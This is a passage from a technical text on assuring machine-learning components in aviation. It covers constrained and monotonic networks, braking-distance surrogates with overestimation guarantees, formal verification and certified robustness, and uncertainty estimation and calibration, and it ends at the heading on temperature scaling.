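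Developers can sample more time points near the start, which exposes the collapse. They can also write v(t) = 70 + t · N(t), where N is the network. The starting speed is then right whatever N outputs, so the two terms no longer need balancing. Projection layers extend this approach. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) tests one on extractive distillation, an industrial process for separating liquids, in which four linear constraints connect nine outputs. The projected network met the constraints to numerical precision and had a lower mean squared error than the same network without them. This result is encouraging, but linear constraints are the easiest case.

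A hybrid model keeps an explicit model in operation next to the learned one. Von Rueden and colleagues describe systems in which a simulation makes the prediction and the network learns only the systematic difference between simulation and measurement. If s(x) is the simulated value, the output might be

y = s(x) + c · tanh(N(x))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the network can change the simulation's result by at most c. Engineers can then base much of their argument on the simulation, which they know how to check. However, the component cannot fully correct a simulation that is wrong by more than c. ANITI, the AI institute in Toulouse, uses "hybrid AI" more broadly to mean integrating symbolic methods with machine learning, and EASA is extending its guidance to such systems.

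### Networks that can only increase

Engineers often know that raising one quantity never lowers another. A function that behaves this way for every input is called monotonic (non-decreasing), and developers can guarantee this property through the network's structure. If no weight is negative and every neuron's non-linear function is non-decreasing, each layer is non-decreasing, and so is the whole network. For an input that should lower the output, such as headwind in a braking calculation, the first-layer weights are instead zero or negative. For an input whose direction of effect is unknown, they can have any sign. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises this method and traces the basic idea back to 1993.

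ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. Sums and chains of ReLUs with non-negative weights are also convex, so a network built this way cannot represent a function that rises and then levels off. Developers long avoided this problem by using bounded functions such as tanh, but these slow training, and the resulting network cannot follow a trend beyond a fixed range.

Sartor and colleagues proved that ReLU works after all if every weight is zero or negative and the network has at least four layers. Such a network can approximate any monotonic function. Two negative signs cancel, so the output still rises with the input, but the shape can now bend the other way. For example,

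1 − ReLU(1 − x)

equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on.

### Estimating braking distance

Aircraft can carry a system that warns the crew when they are likely to run off the end of the runway, and a 2017 standard, ED-250, sets minimum performance for it. The system needs an estimate of the braking distance. Ducoffe (2022) explains in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that manufacturers' detailed physical models usually need too much memory and computing time to run on board. A surrogate, which is a small neural network trained to imitate one of these models, can replace it. The crew may get a needless warning if the surrogate overestimates the distance, or no warning if it underestimates it.

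Ordinary training treats overestimates and underestimates alike and produces both. In Ducoffe's industrial case, a network trained on 544,000 samples to minimize mean squared error got that error down to 5.3, but it underestimated the reference model 55% of the time. A loss that penalized underestimates more heavily only reduced this to 53%.

Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, therefore add a constant to every prediction. They call a surrogate g (1 − ε)-safe with respect to the reference model f if

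P( g(X) ≥ f(X) ) ≥ 1 − ε

where X is an input drawn from a chosen distribution. The engineers run both models on n fresh calibration samples and find the largest underestimate:

t* = maxᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ) )

Adding t* to all predictions removes every underestimate from the calibration set. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the rate of underestimates on new inputs by the observed rate plus a small remainder. However, it normally requires the surrogate to be fixed before looking at the samples, and t* is calculated from those samples. The researchers therefore proved a bound that holds for all shifts at once, including one chosen after seeing the samples.

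For the largest underestimate in particular, there is a shorter argument. Call a shift bad if it leaves more than a share ε of all inputs underestimated. The shift t* can be bad only if all n samples happened to miss that share, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small risk δ gives approximately

ε = ln(1/δ) / n

With the 181,000 calibration samples in Ducoffe's case and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The more general bound gave 4 × 10⁻⁴. On a separate test set, the rate of underestimates was at most 10⁻⁵.

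The shift raised the surrogate's mean squared error from about 5 to between 94 and 142, depending on the training loss. The lowest error, 94, came from a loss that includes an estimate of the later shift, which trains the network to avoid the rare large underestimates that make t* large. Even with this loss, the root-mean-square error was about four times its value before the shift (√(94/5.3) ≈ 4.2).

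The guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of either model, but it requires independent samples from the distribution of real landings. Suppose the engineers instead sample uniformly from the whole permitted range of inputs, while real landings fall evenly within 1% of it. If all the underestimates lie in that 1%, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ becomes 4% of landings. Even with the right distribution, the rate is an average, so the surrogate could underestimate on every landing with a tailwind on a flooded runway if such landings were no more than one in 2,500. The very small δ does not rule this out, because δ is the risk that the calibration samples were misleading, not the rate of underestimates. The surrogate is also compared only with the reference model, so any mistake in that model carries over to the surrogate.

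Monotonicity can replace the probability with a statement about every input. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, divide the range of inputs into boxes. At the lowest corner a of each box, the surrogate must output at least the reference model's value at the highest corner b. For any x in the box,

g(x) ≥ g(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x)

The first and last steps use the monotonicity of the surrogate and of the reference model, and the middle step is the condition on the corners. Training may not satisfy that condition at every corner, but the engineers can check each one, and if any fails they enlarge the network and train again.

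Narrower boxes reduce the surrogate's overestimate but increase the number of boxes. For example, a hypothetical aircraft stops in 1,200 metres from 65 metres per second, and its stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed. From 60 metres per second it needs 1,022 metres, but if one box covers both speeds, the surrogate has to output at least 1,200, an excess of 178 metres. A box covering only 60 to 61 metres per second reduces the excess to 34 metres. With six inputs, however, dividing each range five times more finely produces 15,625 times as many boxes.

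Gauffriau and colleagues tried the method on an aircraft function with six inputs, which Ducoffe's slides present as part of the braking-distance work. An ordinary network had a root mean square error of 3.3, while the one guaranteed to overestimate had an error of 309.3. They also trained an ordinary network on the reference values plus 300. Its error was 302.6, and it also overestimated on every test point, but there was no proof that it always would. On average, the corner conditions alone required predictions 263 above the true value, so most of the loss came from the boxes rather than the network. The team still considered the results acceptable for the application.

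The chain of inequalities also fails if the reference model is not monotonic. If it has a hump inside a box, perhaps because some automatic setting changes at a certain speed, the values at the corners will not reveal it. For the surrogate, engineers can at least test for monotonicity instead of imposing it. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) computes bounds on the share of the input space where a trained braking-distance network is not monotonic.

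### Logical rules for road scenes

Domain knowledge about road scenes mostly takes the form of logical rules. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 such rules to a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Each bounding box in a frame can have any number of 41 labels, which describe the type of road user or traffic light, its actions and its location. Most of the rules prevent two labels from appearing together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the example that a traffic light cannot turn left. Other rules involve more labels, such as the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules reduce the possible label combinations from 2⁴¹, about two trillion, to just under five million.

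Six standard video models broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, at every score threshold the researchers tried. That figure probably makes the predictions look more contradictory than they were. Two of the rules require labels to be present, and a prediction with no labels breaks exactly those two. Most predictions broke roughly two rules, so many of the violations may be missing labels. Still, all six models labelled some traffic lights as both red and green.

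The researchers first tried a penalty. Since logic deals in true and false while a network outputs scores between 0 and 1, they needed a graded version of each rule, and they compared three. For "not both red and green", with scores r and g, the penalties work out as follows:

| Version | Penalty | For r = 0.7, g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | r · g | 0.42 |
| Gödel | min(r, g) | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, r + g − 1) | 0.3 |

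The penalties often improved accuracy but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. One possible reason is that a prediction can break a rule without being penalized. With the Łukasiewicz version, if the scores for red and green are both 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the model reports a light that is both red and green, but the penalty is zero.

They then used a solver to correct each prediction. Each label had a weight, and the solver looked for the set of labels to switch with the lowest total weight that satisfied all 243 rules. This problem is intractable in general, but here it took about a millisecond at most. When all labels had the same weight, accuracy fell for all six models. When labels that the model usually gets right had higher weights, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The best model combined a Łukasiewicz penalty with corrected outputs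 and scored 31.81 out of 100 for mean average precision, compared with 30.78 for the original and 31.78 for the penalty alone. Correction therefore made every prediction obey the rules but added almost nothing to accuracy, and the corrected model was still wrong very often.

The choice of rules was also a compromise. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because a hard constraint would have hidden pedestrians who cross elsewhere. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some of the human labels contradicted it. For a safety-critical component, correcting the labels would be better, and the researchers note that writing rules can help to prevent annotation errors. They don't claim that the list is complete, and they compare the work to requirements engineering, which has to involve the system's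 stakeholders.

Correction can also hide evidence of an error, which matters when safety is at stake. Suppose a light is really red, and the model gives 0.6 to red and 0.7 to green. The contradiction is a sign that something is wrong. If a solver drops red because that requires the smaller change, it removes this sign and outputs a consistent and confident "green". A projection layer also hides evidence of an error when it narrows a 26-pixel runway to 20 pixels without reporting the change. Developers can avoid this by measuring the violation before correcting it and passing the measurement on with the output, so that the rest of the system can reject a prediction that needed a large correction.

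## Proving properties of a trained model

Constraints built into a model limit its outputs in advance. Developers can also take a model that is already trained, freeze its weights and prove something about the function they have. What they prove has the form

for every input x in D, the output f(x) lies in P

where D is a stated region of inputs and P is a stated set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. A verifier that is sound but incomplete sometimes has to answer "unknown".

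Suppose the runway detector is given a test image with the runway 2 kilometres away, and D is the set of images that differ from it by at most one grey level out of 255 in each pixel. The property might be that the centre of the box moves by no more than 3 pixels for any image in D. With the focal length of 887 pixels used earlier, that is about 7 metres sideways. Testing a million noisy copies of the image would check a million points of D, whereas a proof covers all of D. The proof doesn't cover images outside D, so the next test image needs its own proof.

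### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

Both distances here are Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences. Suppose a simple classifier outputs one number for "runway visible" and another for "no runway", and the larger one decides. The margin M is the gap between them. To flip the answer, the outputs have to meet, and the shortest way is for each to move by M/2. That is a distance of √((M/2)² + (M/2)²), or M/√2, so the input must move by at least

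r = M / (√2 · L)

No change to the input smaller than r can alter the model's answer, so r is called the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives the formula for r in terms of the margin and the Lipschitz constant, for any number of classes. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that a larger radius cannot be certified from those two quantities alone.

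If the outputs are 2.5 and 0.5 and L = 1, the margin is 2 and the radius is 1.41. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers changing any single pixel from black to white. But brightening every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 grey image by c is a change of length 1,024c, so the certificate covers a uniform brightening of only 0.0014, about a third of a grey level.

The radius also depends on how tightly the developers can bound L. Each linear layer stretches distances by at most a factor called its spectral norm, and ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the norms is a valid bound. If ten layers each have a norm of 2, the bound is 1,024 and the radius in the example falls to 0.0014. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore keep every layer's factor at or below 1 and train for wide margins. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of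 such designs, which need only a single run of the network to produce a certificate.

Lipschitz networks long performed poorly on large image tasks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

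### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. To certify one image, the algorithm

1. classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent answer as its candidate A;
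2. classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for A;
3. computes a lower confidence bound p_A on the true probability of A; and
4. abstains if p_A is one half or less, and otherwise returns A with a radius.

The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The algorithm sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

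Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the copies classified as A from the rest, which lie on the side the cloud moves towards. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half if ‖δ‖ is less than R.

If σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as "runway visible", the lower bound on the probability of that label is about 0.989 at 99.9% confidence. The radius is therefore 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because 100,000 samples cannot rule out that the model would very rarely give a different one.

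The formula is exact, but nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Estimating it from samples leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that the returned radius is too large. Developers who certify 10,000 images should therefore allow for about ten false certificates. This chance comes from the random noise drawn for each image, whereas a statistical bound on average error depends on how developers sampled data from real operation.

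The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the aircraft would have to run the vote in flight too. In the ImageNet experiments, a vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of images. A vote among 10,000 copies abstained on 1% but took about a hundred times as much computation. Certifying an image took 110 seconds.

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

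### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Formal verification works through the network's own arithmetic. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

We want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method computes the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. Both neurons range from 0 to 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too loose to prove the property. y can't actually reach 1, because that would require x = 1 for the first neuron and x ≤ 0.5 for the second, and both receive the same x. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ranges as independent.

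Linear bound propagation keeps x in the calculation by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. On this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never below (2x − 1)/4. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75

This is better but still above 0.6, so the verifier branches. It splits the range at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. To the left, both neurons output 0, and so does the network. To the right, h₁ equals x exactly and h₂ is at least (2x − 1)/2, which gives

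y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5

Both parts satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. If the limit were 0.4, the verifier would keep splitting and also try individual inputs. One such input, x = 0.5, gives y = 0.5, which is a counterexample.

Each ReLU neuron doubles the number of possible branch combinations, which makes full test coverage of a network intractable. Verification has the same problem, but only for neurons that can switch branches within the region being verified. The method is therefore practical only when good bounds determine most branches early.

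### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. Because the inputs are few and are all physical quantities, engineers can state requirements over whole ranges of situations instead of around single examples.

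Katz and colleagues published ten such properties in 2017 with their solver Reluplex. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, making 186 cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks break the stated requirement in about a quarter of the cases. In a new benchmark on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, four tools refuted monotonicity in all 50 cases, so the corner argument used earlier for braking distance would fail for these networks.

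VNN-COMP runs every year on standard hardware. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 cases in 24 benchmarks, and the time limits within one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the cases, however, came from one benchmark with text classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled them all. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%. Its results on some of the others vary widely:

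| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 min on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
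| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool settled every case for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those cases let only one pixel vary. It left 77 cases open for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The percentages also do not estimate how many ordinary images a developer could certify, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the cases. For the transformers and the 100-class photographs, they removed cases that a basic method could already prove.

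Verifiers also contain bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark's makers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would reveal few false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases with no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI programming tool. An assurance argument needs more than a good competition record, and the organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

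Training a network to make proofs about it easier can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the permitted change was 2 grey levels per pixel, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and 66.0% were both classified correctly and proven to keep the same classification under any permitted change. At 8 grey levels, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

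### Camera motion, fog and glare

Real disturbances rarely look like a few grey levels of noise. If haze replaces 30% of the light from a scene with white, a black pixel rises by 77 grey levels. If the camera turns by 1°, a runway in the centre of the image moves by about 15 pixels (887 × tan 1°), which is twice the runway's width in the image at a distance of 6 kilometres. A region of pixel changes large enough to include the turned image would also include images with the runway erased, so no useful detector could pass a check over the whole region.

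It is better to have the verifier vary the physical cause of an image change than the pixels themselves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) do this for camera motion in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. For a flat scene, geometry determines where each pixel of the moved image comes from in the original, so they can write each pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement. They enclose that function between straight-line segments and pass these bounds to a verifier, which then has to consider a range of angles or distances instead of all possible pixel changes.

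The method was tested on a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, trained on LARD images without special measures for robustness. It certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. The bounds include more images than the camera could produce, so a missing certificate does not prove that the classifier fails. However, an aircraft on approach moves and turns much more than these amounts. The success rate is far higher on the competition's own camera-motion benchmark, at 99 cases out of 100, but the movements there are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

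A detector is harder to specify than a classifier because its box should follow the runway when the camera turns, so P must change with the image. P should also relate the runway's corners to one another, because if each corner may shift by 3 pixels independently, the runway's width can change by 6 pixels. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses this problem with joint specifications for networks that locate keypoints. Bougacha and colleagues also cite work by Kouvaros and others that verifies keypoint networks used to estimate an aircraft's position and orientation.

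Fog and glare need models of their own. A uniform haze is easy to write down:

x′ = (1 − t) · x + t · w

where w is the brightness of the haze and t runs from 0 to, say, 0.3. But real fog hides the far end of a runway more than the near end, so a proof for uniform haze does not cover it. For effects without a simple formula, researchers can attach an image generator to the front of the network and verify the two together. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an aircraft taxiing controller. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, but their proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that a real camera's images are among them.

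### From the verified model to the deployed one

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded ones. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first addition. If the computer subtracts before it adds, the result is 1. Parallel processors may change the order of additions from run to run, so the network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

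*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness results. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic operations, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect this. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the proof still applies to a different function from the one that runs on the aircraft.

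In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined three image classifiers trained normally, without sabotage. He found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. He then altered the weights of a digit classifier to magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false.

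Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole region and requires a margin large enough to cover both that error and the Lipschitz term. The check takes milliseconds per image and reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on his CIFAR-10 model. It assumes a standard rounding rule for every operation, so developers have to confirm that the aircraft's processor and software follow that rule.

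Besides rounding, a proof about a detector's network can leave out the software that resizes the camera image before the network runs and selects among overlapping boxes afterwards. For example, the properties in a VNN-COMP benchmark based on the object detector YOLO apply to the network's raw outputs, before any such selection. If the developers later compress the weights or change the resizing method, they change the function being computed and must repeat the proof or show that it still applies.

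### Requirements without a formal statement

The most important requirement for the runway detector is that it finds the runway in every image within the operational design domain (ODD). Developers cannot write this requirement in the form given at the start of this section, because no formula defines the set of all images that show a runway. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that in such cases they often resort to testing on held-out data.

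Local robustness is a weaker substitute because it shows only that the output is stable near a given image. Someone still has to check that the output for that image is right. A detector that marks a taxiway as the runway satisfies the property if it makes the same mistake under every small disturbance. Even certificates for thousands of test images don't cover the inputs between them, including any conditions the developers failed to photograph.

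Proofs can therefore support much more of the safety argument for a component with a few physical inputs, such as a collision-avoidance or braking-distance network, than for one that processes images. For the runway detector, the counterexamples may be more useful than the proofs. Each is a specific image on which the detector fails, and developers can inspect it, reproduce the failure on the real hardware and use it to decide what data to collect next.

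## Estimating and calibrating a model's uncertainty

Proofs and tests cover only some of the images that a runway detector will process in operation. For the rest, an estimate of how likely each output is to be right would help, but ordinary training does not make the detector's confidence score such an estimate.

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into scores that add up to 1:

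pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2 for "runway" and 0 for "no runway" give "runway" a score of 0.88. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 gives the same answer with a score of 0.98. The usual loss is −ln of the score for the right class, so once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the loss without changing any answers. Training therefore tends to push the scores towards 1, even if accuracy on new images stays the same.

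Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* that a detector's single score for an object also does not measure how precisely the model has located each of the object's points, such as the corners of a runway.

### Noise in the world and lack of knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about that process. For example, when a runway is far away, blur and camera noise hide the exact position of its edges. This uncertainty is aleatoric because collecting more training images would not remove it. If the training images include no snow, the uncertainty about snowy runways is epistemic, and adding images of snow should reduce it.

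The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which normally counts as random but becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's physical state. Similarly, a sharper camera would reduce the "irreducible" uncertainty about the runway's edges.

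### Predicting the size of the error

A network can output a standard deviation σ alongside each coordinate. If r is the coordinate's error, the training loss is

r² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 at σ = 1, 1.19 at σ = 2 and 1.51 at σ = 4. Over many similar images, the best σ² is the average squared error, so σ estimates the typical error on images like those in the training set. This method adds little computation because the network still runs only once.

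Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained such networks on LARD images to locate a runway's four corners. The average error was below one pixel, but the predicted standard deviations would have to be about 20% larger to match the errors on the validation images. This matters most for large errors because, if errors follow a bell curve, those beyond four predicted standard deviations would occur about 14 times as often as predicted. The mismatch could be larger at unfamiliar airports, because the validation images were a random sample of the LARD training set, which has many near-duplicates.

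In a project led by Airbus, Klushyn and colleagues instead left a trained network unchanged and added outputs that predict each corner's spread in both directions and the correlation between them. The original predictions stay the same, so developers do not have to validate them again. The extra outputs add 4–16% to the computation.

### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

A deep ensemble consists of k networks that developers train separately, from different random starting weights, and whose outputs they average. Training, memory and computation all cost k times as much. If member m predicts a position μₘ with standard deviation σₘ, and μ̄ is the average position, the ensemble's variance is

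(1/k) · Σ σₘ² + (1/k) · Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first sum is the average noise that the members predict, which researchers usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the members' disagreement, which they read as epistemic. An invented example with three members locating the runway's left edge works out as follows:

| Member | Position μₘ (pixels) | σₘ² | (μₘ − μ̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | 9 |
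| B | 503 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 506 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 503 | 3 | 6 |

The total variance is 9, so the standard deviation is 3 pixels, and two thirds of the variance comes from disagreement between the members. But if all three members mistake the same taxiway for the runway, the disagreement is zero. This can easily happen because the members share their training data and its gaps. For classifiers, the same split uses entropy instead of variance. The entropy of the averaged scores equals the members' average entropy plus a disagreement term called mutual information.

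Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, so training takes little computation, but the network must run many times on each image. The method trains the network with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and keeps dropout on in operation. It then measures how much the outputs vary between runs on the same image. This variation shows how sensitive the output is to changes around one trained solution, whereas separately trained networks can arrive at quite different solutions.

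Dropout is one of several approximations to Bayesian inference, which would average over all possible weights θ in proportion to their probability given the data:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes two other approximations. The Laplace method places a bell curve around the trained weights, often only those of the last layer, and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. SWAG fits a bell curve to weights saved during training. With either method, the spread of the predictions reflects only weights that are plausible under the chosen curve.

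An evidential network needs only one run per image. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible scores, rather than a single set of scores. For two classes, the parameters (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give an average score of 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.12 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second. Larger parameters are supposed to mean more evidence, but a label gives only the right class, not how much evidence the network should report. Mucsányi and colleagues found evidential networks considerably better than other methods at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. However, the evidential networks' lower accuracy cancelled this advantage in a test that let the models abstain on uncertain images.

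### Can the two kinds be separated?

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet. In all twelve methods that can split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They obtained a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's score with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2022) had found in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that ensembles separate the two kinds best overall, but they may still separate them poorly.

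Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many different quantities. For example, "epistemic" can mean uncertainty about a network's weights or the amount by which more data would reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. These can differ a lot because many settings of the weights produce the same predictions. The paper proposes starting from the decision at hand and measuring uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker should expect from the best available action. *Position* (2025) shows that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite results. If only two plausible models remain, and each is certain of a prediction that contradicts the other's, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero when defined by how many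 models remain plausible.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data removes, conflicts with its usual measure, mutual information. In Young's example, a hidden coin determines the label at location B, but all the data comes from location A, where the labels don't depend on the coin. Mutual information counts the uncertainty about B as epistemic, yet no amount of data from A reduces it, while a single label from B removes it. Similarly, another million images of dry runways at noon may do little to improve a detector's performance on wet runways at dusk.

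Young also trained ensembles of eight networks on a noisy version of this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The disagreement fell because all the networks had learned the same correct hedge, a score of 0.5, which passes every calibration check. This result applies to networks trained over many random versions of a problem, which is not how developers usually build a detector. For linear models trained on a single dataset, Young shows that the disagreement instead depends on the scale of the random starting weights.

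For a safety argument, developers therefore have to test directly whether an uncertainty estimate rises in unfamiliar conditions, because the label "epistemic" is not evidence that it will.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts n predictions into bands by score. If band j holds nⱼ predictions with mean score confⱼ, of which a share accⱼ is right, then

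ECE = Σ (nⱼ / n) · |accⱼ − confⱼ|

Here are invented results for 1,000 boxes from the runway detector:

| Score band | Boxes | Mean score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, so the scores are wrong by 7 percentage points on average.

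Overall, 77% of these boxes are correct. If the detector gave every box a score of 0.77, the ECE would fall to zero, but the score would no longer distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones. Valentin and colleagues make the same point with a weather forecast that gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected result. One such rule is the Brier score, the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a box is right with probability p, the expected value is

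p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

which is lowest at s = p. If every box in the table has its band's mean score, the detector's Brier score is 0.163, while the constant 0.77 gets 0.177. Lower is better, so the Brier score favours the overconfident but informative detector, and ECE favours the useless one. ECE also depends on the choice of bands and is unreliable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out.

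### Temperature scaling

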